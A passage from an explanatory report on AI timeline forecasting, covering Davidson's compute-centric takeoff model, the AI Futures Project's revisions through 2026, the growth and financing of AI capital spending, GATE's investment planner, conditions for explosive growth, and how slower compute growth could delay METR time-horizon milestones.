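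The model also assumes that once AI can do about 6% of cognitive tasks, which would be worth some $3 trillion a year, investors recognise what is coming and raise spending as fast as they can. When Davidson wrote, the world was spending about $100 billion a year on hardware research and $20 billion on AI software research, so spending had a lot of room to grow. More spending leads to better AI, which does more of the research and justifies still more spending.

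The model doesn't treat training data as a separate input or include any delay between developing a system and using it. Leaving out the delay makes takeoff faster, because every improvement feeds back into research immediately.

### Where the ten years came from

Davidson gives three reasons why his median date is ten years earlier than Cotra's. His model allows more spending on the largest training run, counts the research done by AI, and lets developers reach full automation sooner by using a great deal of compute to run their systems. He doesn't say how many years each contributes. He also doesn't list the switch from assuming a fixed rate of progress to tying progress to spending on human research, so that switch apparently did little on its own to bring the date forward.

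His estimates of takeoff give a rough idea of the part due to automation.

| Calculation | Length of takeoff |
|---|---|
| Simple estimate, human investment only | 8 years |
| Full model, human investment only | 12 years |
| Full model, with AI automation | 5 years |
| Median of simulations that vary the assumptions | 3 years |

In the simple estimate, effective compute grows about fivefold a year at first, then about 2.5-fold a year once developers can no longer increase the share of the world's chips that goes into one training run. The full model adds further bottlenecks to investment, which lengthen takeoff to 12 years. Automation then shortens it to 5 years, in line with Davidson's summary figure of about a 2.5-fold reduction.

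So automation saves about seven years in the best-guess scenario, and a little more if AI helps with research before the 20% threshold. That figure comes from a single scenario, while 2053 and 2043 are medians over a wide range of training requirements, so automation doesn't necessarily explain seven of the ten years between them. The seven years also partly reflect extra spending, because automation enlarges the economy that pays for training runs. Automation was probably the largest of the three causes, but the published results don't support anything more exact.

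The last row of the table is lower than the third for two reasons. If full automation is easy, the gap below it can't be very large, and this limit lowers the typical gap in the simulations to about 2,000-fold. AI research may also be easier to automate than the rest of the economy, in which case AI would already be doing much of that research when takeoff begins.

Davidson adjusted the simulation results by judgement to get his own probabilities, which assume that full automation happens by 2100. He described them as "not robust". The last column shows what he would believe if the median training requirement were about 10^31 operations instead of 10^36.

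| Takeoff takes less than | Whole economy | AI research tasks only | Whole economy, lower requirement |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 10% | – | – |
| 1 year | 25% | 10% | 40% |
| 3 years | 50% | 30% | 70% |
| 10 years | 80% | 70% | 90% |

A lower requirement makes takeoff faster as well as earlier. The gap is likely to be smaller. Developers would also still be using only a small share of the world's chips when they began to cross it, so they could increase that share quickly. He also thought AI would probably take less than a year to go from matching professionals at every cognitive task to far surpassing them.

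### Why a slower takeoff can mean an earlier arrival

For a given difficulty of full automation, Davidson's model gives an earlier arrival date when takeoff is slower. In the model, takeoff is slower when there is a wider gap between the compute needed for 20% automation and the compute needed for full automation. If the compute needed for full automation is fixed, a wider gap means that 20% automation requires less. AI then becomes useful sooner, so it starts helping with research and attracting investment sooner.

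Suppose full automation needs 10^10 times today's effective compute. Under a fixed rate, effective compute grows 2.5-fold a year throughout. Under a simplified research-driven rule, it grows at that rate until AI can do 20% of tasks, then about 6.3-fold a year, which is twice as fast on a logarithmic scale.

| Gap between 20% and full automation | Fixed rate: takeoff | Fixed rate: arrival | Research-driven: takeoff | Research-driven: arrival |
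|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100-fold | 5 years | 25 years | 2.5 years | 22.5 years |
| 10,000-fold | 10 years | 25 years | 5 years | 20 years |
| 1,000,000-fold | 15 years | 25 years | 7.5 years | 17.5 years |

If AI progresses at a fixed rate, the size of the gap affects how long takeoff lasts but not when advanced AI arrives. The two are linked only if AI itself changes that rate.

Critics have questioned whether the link would hold outside the model, because whatever widens the gap could also delay arrival. If AI is hard to fit into workplaces, for instance, takeoff would be slow, but AI would also generate less revenue, attract less investment and contribute less to research. Davidson's model treats these as separate settings, so a user can change one without changing the others. The same objection applies to his claim that takeoff won't last more than ten years unless full automation is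 very hard. A shortage of training data for the harder tasks could discourage investors and prolong takeoff even if the compute requirement were modest.

A more technical problem is that the model's code spaces the requirements for easy tasks in proportion to the gap between 20% and full automation. With Davidson's best guesses, automating 20% of tasks takes 10^32 operations and automating 5% takes about 10^30.6. If a user raises the compute requirement for the hardest tasks a thousandfold and leaves the 20% threshold unchanged, the requirement for 5% falls to 10^29.5, about a twelfth of what it was, and the surge of investment arrives roughly two and a half years earlier. A higher estimate for the hardest tasks is not a good reason to lower the estimate for the easiest ones. Some of the benefit of a slow takeoff in the model comes from this spacing, although the basic argument in the table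 above doesn't depend on it.

### How the forecasts did from 2020 to 2025

In 2025 John Crox compared Davidson's model with data collected by Epoch AI, and Alexander used the comparison to judge both Cotra's and Davidson's forecasts. By Alexander's figures, they expected effective compute to grow 3.6-fold a year, but it grew 10.7-fold. At that rate, the 10^13-fold gap would close in under 13 years instead of 23. Five years of such growth would produce about 230 times more effective compute than they expected.

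Algorithms account for a little over three quarters of the forecasts' shortfall, measured on a logarithmic scale. Their efficiency improved threefold a year, against an expected 1.3-fold. Dividing the totals by these numbers implies that physical compute grew about 3.6-fold a year, against an expected 2.8-fold. Both forecasters came close on spending and on the price of computing, but neither allowed for developers training their models for longer.

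Cotra assumed slower algorithmic progress than Hernandez and Brown had found, but that explains less than a third of her error on algorithms. Their rate was only about 1.7-fold a year, so her estimate would have been far too low even if she had used it unchanged. Alexander thinks the deeper problem was relying on image recognition, where researchers had already made many of the easy gains.

Crox's own figures differ from Alexander's, with actual growth of about 12-fold a year against 2.5-fold in Davidson's interactive model. The figures for actual growth differ mostly because of rounding, since both multiply a threefold gain in algorithms by an estimate of growth in physical compute, which Alexander puts at 3.6-fold and Crox at 4- to 5-fold. The expected figures differ in how they treat hardware. In the interactive model, growth in spending and software multiplies to about 2.4-fold a year,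 and Crox describes the model's hardware as improving very slowly. Adding hardware progress at close to the historical rate, as Alexander's comparison does, brings the total most of the way to 3.6-fold.

The forecasts were clearly too slow, but how far off they were is uncertain because both comparisons rely on the imprecise threefold estimate for algorithms.

### Did the research-driven model foresee faster algorithms?

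Modeling software progress as a result of research did not help Davidson predict how fast software would improve. His default settings had research input growing 18% a year, with some further growth from population. At an r of 1.25, that makes algorithms about 25% more efficient each year, almost the same as Cotra's fixed rate. Until AI starts to help with research, a wrong guess about input growth has the same effect as a wrong guess about a fixed rate. Davidson noted in his report that software efficiency was already doubling about once a year, much faster than his settings implied.

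Crox matched the threefold gain by keeping r unchanged and raising the growth of research input to 140% a year, because 2.4^1.25 is about 3. That rate is plausible for a leading company, given that OpenAI's staff has grown 2.3-fold a year. Someone who had foreseen such hiring in 2023 could have used Davidson's equation to predict roughly the right rate of progress. But Crox chose the input growth to match the gain, so the fit shows only that the equation is compatible with fast progress.

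Crox also cut the training requirement 5,000-fold, from 10^36 operations to 2 × 10^32. He judged that the best models of late 2024 could automate about 2.5% of AI research tasks, then used Davidson's spacing between levels of automation to work out how much more compute full automation would need.

| Settings in Davidson's model | Full automation |
|---|---|
| Davidson's best guesses | 2040 |
| Faster growth in compute and algorithms | late 2034 |
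| Lower training requirement | 2032 |
| Both changes | late 2028 |

The starting date is 2040 rather than 2043 because these runs use single best guesses, while 2043 is the median of a distribution. Crox summarised his results as "around 2030" after considering several scenarios. Alexander attributes that date to Epoch AI's growth figures, but those figures alone move the forecast only to late 2034. The other half of the change depends on the 2.5% estimate, which Crox thought could be from 1% to 10%. His most aggressive scenario, in which AI could do every task by the end of 2026, has already failed.

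Faster growth also makes the arrival date depend less on AI doing research. In Crox's central scenario, AI's help brings full automation forward by only one or two years, compared with about seven in Davidson's original best-guess scenario. With growth of 12-fold a year, developers would cross a 10,000-fold gap in under four years even without AI's help, so that help can save less time. For his year-by-year scenarios, Crox set the growth rates by hand until about a year before full automation.

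The choice of model matters much more for what happens next. In the updated simulation, effective compute rises about 10^10-fold in the two years around full automation, compared with 10^5-fold in the previous six years. This growth is probably too fast, because developers in the simulation appear to be able to retrain their largest system continuously and instantly.

Alexander finds it encouraging that correcting one or two numbers in *Biological Anchors* would have given a forecast that still looked good six years later. But Cotra's model was falsely precise, giving less than a 10% chance of dates as early as today's typical forecast. Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, had pointed out that it used single values for growth rates that should have been distributions. The model included uncertainty about the training requirement but almost none about algorithmic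 progress, which made the forecast look more cautious than it was.

### The AI Futures Model

The AI Futures Project, the forecasting group that regards METR's time horizon as the best benchmark for extrapolation, released its own research-driven model in December 2025. It uses a trend in what AI systems can do instead of a comparison with brains. A user first chooses the time horizon at which AI could replace a company's entire coding staff, a milestone the group calls the Automated Coder. The model assumes that time horizons grow with effective compute, so it can convert the chosen horizon into a compute requirement. It then simulates research to estimate when developers will meet that requirement.

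METR's own extrapolation plots the horizon against the calendar, so it can't account for a change in research. In the AI Futures Model, progress towards the milestone slows if growth in compute or staff slows, and speeds up as AI takes over more coding. As in Davidson's model, software progress depends on both research labour and compute for experiments.

After coding, the model tracks research taste, the group's term for skill at choosing good directions and experiments and learning from the results. A Superhuman AI Researcher has taste equal to the best human researcher's and makes human researchers unnecessary. Faster coding helps less and less beyond the first milestone because experiments must wait for computing power, so the speed of takeoff depends mostly on how quickly taste improves. Daniel Kokotajlo and Eli Lifland, two of the model's developers, set the parameter for that improvement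 at 3.0 and 2.1, respectively. According to the AI Futures Project, changing only this parameter from Kokotajlo's value to Lifland's increases the time between Automated Coder and superintelligence from 1 year to 1.75 years.

This model gave later dates than the one the group had used for *AI 2027*, its widely read scenario from April 2025. With Lifland's median settings, full automation of coding moved from January 2027 to December 2031. About two of those five years were added because AI speeds up research less before the milestone in the new model. The old model had assumed that if AI doubled the speed of research, software would improve at twice the percentage rate indefinitely, which amounts to setting β to zero in the law of motion. Slower growth in compute and staff added about a year, counting experiment compute added another, and revised parameters added the last. A more complete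 model of research can therefore forecast a later date, even when it includes help from AI.

In December 2025, Kokotajlo's median forecast for the Automated Coder was about 2030 and Lifland's was about 2032. Both had moved the model's results later to allow for errors and omissions. For comparison, the group reports that *GATE*, Epoch AI's model of AI and the economy, gives full automation in 2034 with its median settings.

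### How much depends on the time horizon

The model still has to assume a shape for the time-horizon trend. Its developers think each doubling should become easier, because AI will eventually outperform people on tasks of any length, which would require an infinite horizon. Kokotajlo calculated that ordinary exponential growth would delay his date for the Automated Coder by five years, to 2034. Exponential growth with the faster doubling time of about four months would give 2030, so the choice of doubling time changes the forecast by about four years even in a research-driven model.

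Thomas Kwa criticised this sensitivity in METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026). He found that one parameter, for how quickly doublings get easier, could move the Automated Coder from 2028 to 2049. His alternative has 8 parameters, compared with 33, and doesn't use time horizons:

dS/dt = (L / (1 − f))^α × C^ζ × S^(1−β)

S is the efficiency of algorithms, L is human research labour, C is compute, and f is the share of research tasks that AI has taken over. The exponents α (alpha) and ζ (zeta) set how much labour and compute contribute, and β is again how much harder progress becomes. The share f follows an S-shaped curve as effective compute, C × S, grows. L is divided by 1 − f because people move to the remaining tasks. When AI does half the tasks, each remaining task gets twice as much labour, and when AI does 99%, each gets a hundred times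 as much.

Kwa's median date for 99% automation of AI research is 2032. The date depends most on β and how much additional effective compute it takes to automate further tasks, and it falls after 2036 only if both values are pessimistic. He concluded that the AI Futures Model's forecasts are fairly robust to simplification. His agreement with that model is not independent evidence, though, because he took many of his parameter ranges from other forecasting models and from asking people in the field.

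His ranges imply an α of around 0.2, so a hundred times as much labour raises research output only about 2.5-fold, and most of the growth in research has to come from compute. Kwa assumes that compute will grow 2.6-fold a year until 2029 and more slowly afterwards. In his model, as in the AI Futures Model, research determines software progress, but the growth of compute is assumed in advance. He points out that nobody can test such a model properly on past data, because AI did very little research before 2025.

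### Revisions during 2026

The AI Futures Project has since revised its dates several times. Its *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (April 2026) moved Kokotajlo's median for the Automated Coder to mid-2028 and Lifland's to mid-2030. They had shortened their estimates of the current doubling time of time horizons from 5.5 months to 4 and 4.5 months. Kokotajlo had also lowered the horizon he thought an Automated Coder would need, from three years of work at 80% reliability to one year, because Claude Opus 4.6 had impressed him. Neither change came from new evidence about the returns to research.

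In August, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, added two other ways to set the compute requirement. One extrapolates company revenue. The other, which they prefer, uses coding uplift, or how many times faster software engineers at AI companies work because of AI. They assume that uplift minus 1 grows exponentially. Kokotajlo's median estimates were a current uplift of 2, a doubling time of 5 months and an uplift of 20 for the Automated Coder, which gives

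5 months × log₂((20 − 1) / (2 − 1)) ≈ 21 months

That points to about May 2028. Uplift is easier to interpret than a time horizon but hard to measure. Based on a METR study, Kokotajlo treated 1.04 as roughly the lowest possible value, while Anthropic's staff put their own uplift at about 4. With the other two numbers unchanged, an uplift of 1.04 would give a date in spring 2030, and an uplift of 4 would give one in autumn 2027.

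All three methods gave similar dates, and Kokotajlo took this as a reason for more confidence. The agreement is weaker evidence than it seems, because the same people chose the parameters for each method and, as the AI Futures Project acknowledges, may have been unconsciously biased towards their existing views. The August version also simulates the training run needed to put new algorithms to use. This corrects Davidson's model, which assumes instant retraining, and makes the fastest takeoffs less likely.

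The largest revision followed METR's November assessment that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as before, mostly because of AI. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) calculated that AI alone was speeding up progress 1.7-fold. Less than three months earlier, even the most aggressive version of their model had given this speedup less than a 4% chance. They all now think a Superhuman AI Researcher will probably arrive in 2027 if nobody deliberately slows development. They put the chance that AI will surpass top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks before 2028 at 35% to 65%.

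To get new dates from the old model, the group kept only the simulations that matched the 1.7-fold speed-up. The median for a Superhuman AI Researcher in those runs is February 2027. The median is later when they also require a 1.2-fold speed-up in May 2026, which implies that AI's contribution has been growing less steeply than in most of the surviving runs. Selecting runs this way is reasonable, but it relies on parameter combinations that the group considered very unlikely in August, and they have not settled on why the model was wrong.

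They also tried simpler methods. Extrapolating the recent improvement in research taste in a straight line, with no further acceleration from AI, gives July or September 2027. Extrapolating staff-reported uplift gives mid-2028. Much of the revision therefore comes from a higher estimate of the current rate of progress, and a forecaster who held that rate constant would reach a similar date.

Tadepalli (2026), in *I don't expect superintelligence in 2027*, accepts that AI research has accelerated but thinks the group has revised its dates too far. METR's evidence concerns AI research, whereas matching experts in every other field may require data that developers can't collect quickly. Tadepalli also thinks growth in experiment compute is a likely cause of the acceleration. If that is right, AI labour contributes less than 1.7-fold, and the group has kept the wrong simulations. Some of the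 extra speed would then last only as long as companies keep expanding experiment compute at the recent pace.

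## Will investment in AI keep growing?

If growth in experiment compute caused part of the recent speed-up, as Tadepalli suspects, AI companies can keep up the pace only by continuing to raise their budgets. Capital spending by Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft, Meta and Oracle rose from about $97 billion in 2020 to more than $400 billion in 2025, as Van Nieuwerburgh reports in *Financing the AI Buildout* (2026), which is growth of about a third a year. It will probably double in 2026, to more than $800 billion. Spending looks likely to grow again in 2027, but it can't keep doubling every year unless AI starts to earn enough to cover it.

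### How fast spending is growing

In the third quarter of 2026, Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta spent over $210 billion, 84% more than a year earlier. Fitzgerald (2026), in *Follow the CAPEX*, estimates their total planned spending for the year at $720 billion to $740 billion and expects about $1 trillion in 2027. Some commitments extend much further into the future. At the end of September, Alphabet alone had agreed to $924 billion of future purchases, plus $152 billion of leases that had not yet started and other obligations.

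Analysts expect growth to slow after that. In December, S&P Global Market Intelligence estimated that the five companies would spend $5.8 trillion between 2026 and 2030, according to 金融界's *5.8万亿美元砸向AI！五大云厂商资本开支将耗尽经营现金流，2028年净债务预测翻倍* (2026). If they spend about $800 billion of that in 2026, their spending would have to grow by an average of roughly 19% a year to reach the total.

Spending would still rise, but compute would grow much more slowly than it does now. With chip performance per dollar improving 1.49-fold a year, the compute purchased with these budgets would grow about 1.8-fold a year. The world's stock of AI compute has doubled every seven months since 2022, or 3.3-fold a year. In a research-driven model, the slower growth in compute matters more than whether spending reaches a new record. The forecast may well be too low, however, since S&P's August estimate was only $5.3 trillion.

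### Data-centre spending and research spending

Capital spending is a poor measure of research input. It pays for buildings, power equipment and chips, and many of those chips are used to serve customers. Some of it has little to do with AI. Amazon's cloud division accounted for only $51 billion of the company's $79 billion in capital spending in the third quarter. Capital spending also excludes researchers' salaries, which make up about a third of the cost of developing a model.

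Figures for a single laboratory come closer to measuring research investment. A 2025 analysis by Epoch AI put OpenAI's spending on compute at about $13 billion in mid-2025, up from $6 billion a year earlier. This total covers more than research, because OpenAI also runs its models for customers.

The cost of training a leading model has been rising faster still, at 3.5-fold a year compared with 2.2-fold for OpenAI's total compute spending. Training runs must therefore take a growing share of the budget. If research compute grew 2.2-fold a year and the final training run took 10% of it in 2024, the final run would take about half by early 2028. Epoch AI estimated in 2025 that companies could keep expanding training compute fivefold a year for another year or two by moving compute from other uses. Companies can continue to train much larger models for a while after growth in their total compute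 slows, but they would have less compute left for experiments.

### Can the companies afford it?

Until recently, the large technology companies could pay for their data centres out of operating cash flow, the money their businesses bring in before investment. Van Nieuwerburgh expects their combined capital spending to exceed operating cash flow for the first time in 2026, and S&P's forecasts have spending above cash flow in each fiscal year from 2026 through 2028. The projected gap widened after the October results, when analysts raised their forecasts for those three years by $189 billion for capital spending but only $102 billion for operating cash flow.

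Free cash flow, the cash left after investment, has shrunk accordingly. Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta together generated $62 billion of it over the past twelve months, down 70% from a year earlier. Amazon's was minus $42.4 billion, as Chittum reports in *Why Big Tech earnings are a crucial report card* (2026).

AI infrastructure companies can borrow to cover the gap between what they invest and what they take in. 许 reports in *AI狂飙背后的“债务黑洞”* that Bank of America estimates eight of these companies will invest $3.7 trillion from 2026 to 2028 and take in $3.3 trillion. The gap is only about 11% of the investment. Debt costs these companies about 5% a year after tax, less than half the cost of raising money from shareholders.

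But borrowing makes investment depend on what lenders believe about AI. In July 2026 the interest premium on AI-related debt jumped, and some companies postponed bond sales. Shareholders have also become less patient. Alphabet's shares fell almost 13% in a day in October, even though its cloud revenue had more than doubled. *What Investment Data Implies about the AI Transition* (Wachter and Wachter, 2026) argues that the largest companies risk bankruptcy unless expected profits grow in line with their spending. Cash flow did not limit investment in 2025, but it had become a soft limit by late 2026.

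### National output, power and construction time

The size of the economy sets a harder limit. Van Nieuwerburgh estimates that building the American data centres planned for completion by 2032, and starting on later ones, will cost $10.3 trillion over eight years. That averages 3.6% of US output a year, a larger share than the country's canal, railway, electrification, highway or telecommunications booms took. If the five companies' spending doubled every year from $800 billion in 2026, it would reach $6.4 trillion in 2029, or about 18% of the average annual output of about $35 trillion that his figures imply. Some of the money goes abroad, but that would let the doubling continue for only another year or so.

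Power and building sites may run short before money does. A campus that draws one gigawatt costs about $41 billion, and Van Nieuwerburgh expects 183 gigawatts to be finished by 2032. He argues that access to electricity and suitable land now matters as much to AI's expansion as better chips and models. Bank of America also thinks power, permits and construction time could be tighter constraints than capital. Economists quoted in CBS News' *Data centers are unpopular* see local opposition as a further threat to investment.

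Epoch AI's 2025 analysis focused on lead time, the delay between planning a project and putting it to use. Larger investments require types of construction that take longer.

| One laboratory's investment in compute | What it has to wait for | Lead time |
|---|---|---|
| Under $30 million | Rented chips | Almost none |
| $30 million to $1 billion | Delivery of its own chips | About 6 months |
| $3 billion | A new data centre | 1–2 years |
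| $10 billion to $30 billion | A very large data centre and a power plant | 2–3 years |
| $30 billion | A major upgrade to a chip factory | About 2 years |
| $300 billion | A new leading-edge chip factory | 4–5 years |

On average, each tenfold increase in scale adds about a year to lead times. At 2.2-fold growth, OpenAI would have a trillion dollars' worth of compute around 2030. Epoch AI moved that date to about 2035 to account for the longer lead times.

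This five-year delay depends on Epoch AI's assumption that investors would pay for one expansion, wait to see what it earned, and only then order the next. Companies can overlap the waiting times by ordering several expansions at once, and many seem to be doing so. The AI industry's off-balance-sheet commitments, mostly leases and purchase agreements, have reached $3.1 trillion, $1.3 trillion of which was added in three months.

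The lead times look realistic. Meta will start leasing large data centres in Texas in 2028 and in Louisiana in 2029. Microsoft lowered its spending plan for 2026 by $5 billion because outside suppliers were late delivering capacity, and its finance chief said demand still exceeded supply. Slow construction held back spending in this case, not a lack of money or customers.

Chip factories are harder to judge. The five companies together now spend more than twice Epoch AI's $300 billion threshold in a single year, and about two thirds of the cost of an AI campus is computing equipment. Either existing factories could expand further than Epoch AI thought, or some of the extra money is going to higher prices instead of more chips.

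### How AI could pay for its own research

If AI makes the economy larger, the same share of output buys more chips and more research, which improve AI and make the economy larger again. Economists call this an economic feedback loop. A narrower version works within a single company, where better models bring in more revenue, which pays for more research.

The narrower loop is already operating. By Benjamin Todd's count, OpenAI and Anthropic had passed a combined $90 billion in annualised revenue by July 2026. Microsoft's cloud revenue grew 48% in the third quarter. But competition could weaken the loop. The price of running leading models has fallen by more than half since June as cheap open models have spread, so companies have to sell more than twice as much to earn the same revenue.

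There is much less evidence of a loop through the whole economy. In *The AI Boom's Two Engines*, Furman (2026) used the Federal Reserve's economic model to simulate the United States without the data-centre boom, and found that construction had raised output by only about 0.3%, because the country imports most of the equipment. Including the boom in share prices raises the effect to 0.6%. Both figures measure the effect of spending on AI, not of using it. Furman thinks AI has begun to raise productivity, but describes the signs as small and debatable. For now, companies are paying for most of the expansion with existing profits and borrowing, in the expectation of later gains.

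### How *GATE* chooses investment

Epoch AI's *GATE* models the economy-wide loop. Most forecasts take a path for spending as an input, but in *GATE* an imaginary planner who runs the whole economy divides output each year between consumption, chips, hardware research, software research and ordinary capital. The planner chooses the plan that gives a typical household the most benefit from consumption over time, with later benefits counting for less.

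Chips wear out or become obsolete at about 30% a year, so the planner has to keep buying them just to stand still. Expanding quickly costs extra, because suppliers need time to add factories and equipment. These adjustment costs multiply the average price of new compute by

((1 + a × x)^χ − 1) / (χ × a × x)

Here x is the compute bought in a year as a fraction of the existing stock, a sets how soon costs start to rise, and χ (chi) sets how steeply they do. Epoch AI considers values of χ above 2. If a is 1 and χ is 3, buying compute equal to 20% of the existing stock costs 1.2 times the normal price per unit, buying 100% costs 2.3 times, and buying 300% costs 7 times. Buying 300% instead of 100% therefore gets three times as much compute for nine times the money. Because of these adjustment costs, investment is spread over several years, and when spending jumps, compute grows proportionally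 less.

Even so, the planner in *AI and explosive growth redux* (Potlogea and Ho, 2025) invests enormous sums from the start. With default settings, the best investment in AI for 2025 is $25 trillion, or 24% of world output. Potlogea and Ho explain that workers around the world earn about $50 trillion a year, and AI could eventually do all of that work. Bringing full automation forward by six months would therefore be worth roughly $25 trillion, even before counting any further growth. The planner knows this in advance and is willing to cut consumption years before AI produces much.

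In the default simulation, growth can exceed 20% a year once AI has automated 30% of tasks, and it reaches 23% as early as 2027. Potlogea and Ho call that date extremely unlikely. The five companies' $800 billion in 2026 is less than 1% of world output, so *GATE* is not a forecast of what investors will do.

### Would real investors spend that much?

One explanation for the gap is that investors can't foresee the gains as the planner does. Another is that they couldn't keep them, because rivals copy good ideas and competition passes much of the benefit to customers. A project can therefore be worth far more to society than to the company that pays for it.

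*GATE* has optional settings for both problems. One makes the planner undervalue research. The other makes the planner unsure how far automation can go, for example by giving a 50% chance that it stops at 30% of tasks. Potlogea and Ho report that a tenfold undervaluation of research barely changed the model's investment in 2025. Adding the uncertainty lowered that investment from 24% to about 15% of world output, still many times the actual level. With both settings on, and with displaced workers unable to move to other tasks, growth is still 12% a year when AI has automated 40% of tasks.

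They don't claim to have explained the rest of the gap. They mention several possible reasons for it, including future regulation and taxes, the cost of automating physical work, and investors' reluctance to believe in something so unusual. They also accept that the model may be wrong in ways investors can see. They still take the result as some evidence that the world invests too little in AI, leaving aside the harm AI might do.

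*GATE*'s test of whether investors can keep the gains is weaker than it seems. The test uses a setting that lowers the apparent value of hardware and software research but not of training runs or chips. Yet *GATE* treats a trained model like a research result, since anyone who has the model can copy it at almost no cost. A company that spends billions on training and then has to cut its prices has the same difficulty recovering its money as one that funds research. Including this in the test would probably reduce investment by more than the research setting does.

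Epoch AI's lead-time analysis, published a few months after Potlogea and Ho's article, calls the $25 trillion result dubious and predicts that real investors will increase their spending in steps while the returns are uncertain. The model behind that result is more useful for showing that there could still be an incentive to invest at spending far above today's level, if AI keeps taking over more tasks.

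### Several kinds of research at once

In *GATE*, AI helps research only by making the economy richer, because the model measures research in money and has no AI researchers. *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) adds them. In its model, better software makes AI workers more productive, those workers help design better chips, and better chips can run more AI workers. Rising output also pays for more of everything. Growth becomes explosive, meaning that the growth rate keeps rising, if these loops together outweigh the growing difficulty of finding new ideas.

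A simplified version shows where such a condition comes from. Suppose AI does a share f of the tasks in every sector and the amount of AI labour grows at rate G. Leaving out growth in the number of people, labour in each sector then grows at f × G. Multiplying by the returns to research in each field gives

growth of software efficiency = r(software) × f × G

growth of chip performance per dollar = r(chips) × f × G

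growth of output = (1 + r(general) / labour's share) × f × G

The last line allows ordinary capital to grow with output. If spending on chips is a constant share of output, AI labour grows at the sum of all three rates. Growth accelerates when that sum is larger than G, which means that

f × (r(software) + r(chips) + 1 + r(general) / labour's share) > 1

Estimates from earlier sections give an r of about 1 for software, 5 for chips and 0.32 for technology in general. With labour's share of output at 60%, the term in brackets comes to 7.5, and growth becomes explosive once AI does about 13% of tasks. Davidson, Halperin and colleagues report the same threshold in *Supercharging AI into explosive growth*, a summary of their work.

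Removing parts of the bracket shows how much each loop contributes.

| Assumption | Bracket | Share of tasks AI must do |
|---|---|---|
| All loops operate | 7.5 | 13% |
| Spending on chips stays constant | 6.0 | 17% |
| Chips stop improving | 2.5 | 40% |
| Both | 1.0 | 100% |

The threshold is low mainly because of chips, whose r of 5 reflects half a century in which the industry could keep shrinking transistors. If chips approached a physical limit, the threshold would triple, and the economic loop would determine whether growth could still become explosive before full automation. Davidson and colleagues also find that chip research matters most. They estimate that automating a task in chip research counts about ten times as much as automating one in ordinary production, although the simplified condition gives a ratio of five.

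AI doesn't have to spread evenly across sectors for growth to accelerate. In one of the paper's simulations, AI does all software research but only 5% of tasks elsewhere, and output becomes infinite within six years. As in Solomonoff's model, the infinity means only that the equations break down. Growth also accelerates under the simplified condition, since software contributes 1 to the total and the other sectors together add 0.33. Whether software could accelerate without the other sectors is a separate question.

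Passing the threshold doesn't guarantee a fast transition. Davidson and colleagues note that just above it, growth could take decades to become extreme, and the time needed to build power plants and chip factories would slow each round of the loop. Their 13% figure also depends on AI labour continuing to add to output however scarce human labour becomes. If some essential tasks still need people, each additional AI worker would add less than the one before. They reply that growth can still accelerate if AI takes over the remaining tasks quickly enough, so the result depends on the speed of automation as well as its level.

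By their estimates, automating 8% of tasks throughout the economy would eventually double its growth rate. Furman finds faint signs of higher productivity, which suggests that the United States is not yet close to that level of automation, or that the effects take years to appear. Until economic growth speeds up, investment can grow faster than the economy does now only by taking a larger share of it.

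## What happens to the timing if investment slows or is cut?

If AI companies can't keep raising their budgets at the present pace, advanced AI will probably arrive later. How much later depends on whether slower budget growth also slows the search for better algorithms. In November 2025, Whitfill and colleagues calculated that if it does, halving the growth of computing power would halve the growth of time horizons.

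### Why horizons might grow in proportion to compute

They assume that a model's time horizon depends only on its effective compute. If a 1% rise in effective compute raises the horizon by γ (gamma) per cent, then

growth of horizon = γ × (growth of training compute + growth of algorithmic efficiency)

Experiment compute is the only research input, so on the steady path algorithmic efficiency grows r times as fast as experiment compute. If a company divides its research compute between training and experiments in constant proportions, both grow as fast as the total, which gives

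growth of horizon = γ × (1 + r) × growth of research compute

In the bracket, the 1 is the effect of larger training runs and r is the effect of better algorithms. With γ = 0.454 and r = 0.95, the horizon grows about 0.89 times as fast as compute, which fits the nearly parallel lines in OpenAI's record.

Growth here is measured on a logarithmic scale, so halving it means going from, for example, fourfold a year to twofold. If algorithms instead kept improving 3.5-fold a year no matter how much companies spent, the same slowdown in compute growth would reduce horizon growth by only about a quarter.

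When Whitfill and colleagues add researchers to the equation, with OpenAI's staff growing 1.6-fold a year regardless of compute, halving compute growth cuts horizon growth by about 45% instead of 50%. They give staff two thirds of the weight in research input. Ho and Whitfill's calculation, reported by Tadepalli, gives two thirds to compute, but swapping the weights changes the result by only a few percentage points. Automated AI researchers could make a much bigger difference, because their numbers can grow far faster than a company's staff. The proportional rule holds only while compute limits research more than labour does, an assumption that Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* disputes.

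### A test on two model families

The rule also requires γ to stay constant as models improve. If it does, a plot of horizon against training compute on logarithmic scales should be a straight line within each family of models trained with the same recipe, and the slope should be the same for every family.

Whitfill and colleagues checked this on Meta's Llama 3.1 and Alibaba's Qwen 2.5, using 30 data points spanning a roughly 10,000-fold range of compute. After giving each combination of model family and benchmark its own starting level, they found that a single shared slope explained 90.6% of the remaining variation (R² of 0.906). The largest models fell somewhat below the line, possibly because Meta trained its 8-, 70- and 405-billion-parameter models on the same text, which left the biggest with too little for its size. Replacing each model's actual compute with the amount an efficient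 training run would have needed for the same result raised the R² to 0.949.

Most of these horizons are estimated from benchmark scores. The Llama models were tested on METR's own tasks, but less carefully than METR usually tests models. Even after the adjustment, the trend shows some sign of bending downwards, and a curve fits the data better than a straight line, with an R² of 0.972. The curve lengthens the projected delay in reaching a one-week horizon from two years to seven, so the straight-line forecasts may underestimate the delay.

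A more basic limitation is that the test holds algorithms fixed. It supports the link between effective compute and horizons, but it can't show that experiment compute drives algorithmic progress, because the lines would be just as straight if algorithms improved on a fixed schedule.

### The 2025 forecast and what has overtaken it

To turn the rule into dates, Whitfill and colleagues used OpenAI's spending projections from September 2025, in which compute grows at close to its historical rate until about 2028 and then more slowly. They assumed that compute growth would stay at its 2029–2030 rate after 2030 and that chips would keep getting cheaper at the same pace as before.

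On that path, models reach a one-month horizon at 50% reliability in 2033, compared with 2029 if the old trend continues. At 80% reliability, they reach it seven years later than they would on the old trend. The delay is longer because a model's horizon at 80% reliability is always shorter than at 50%, so more of the remaining growth falls in the slow period after 2028. For the same reason, a spending slowdown delays distant milestones more than near ones.

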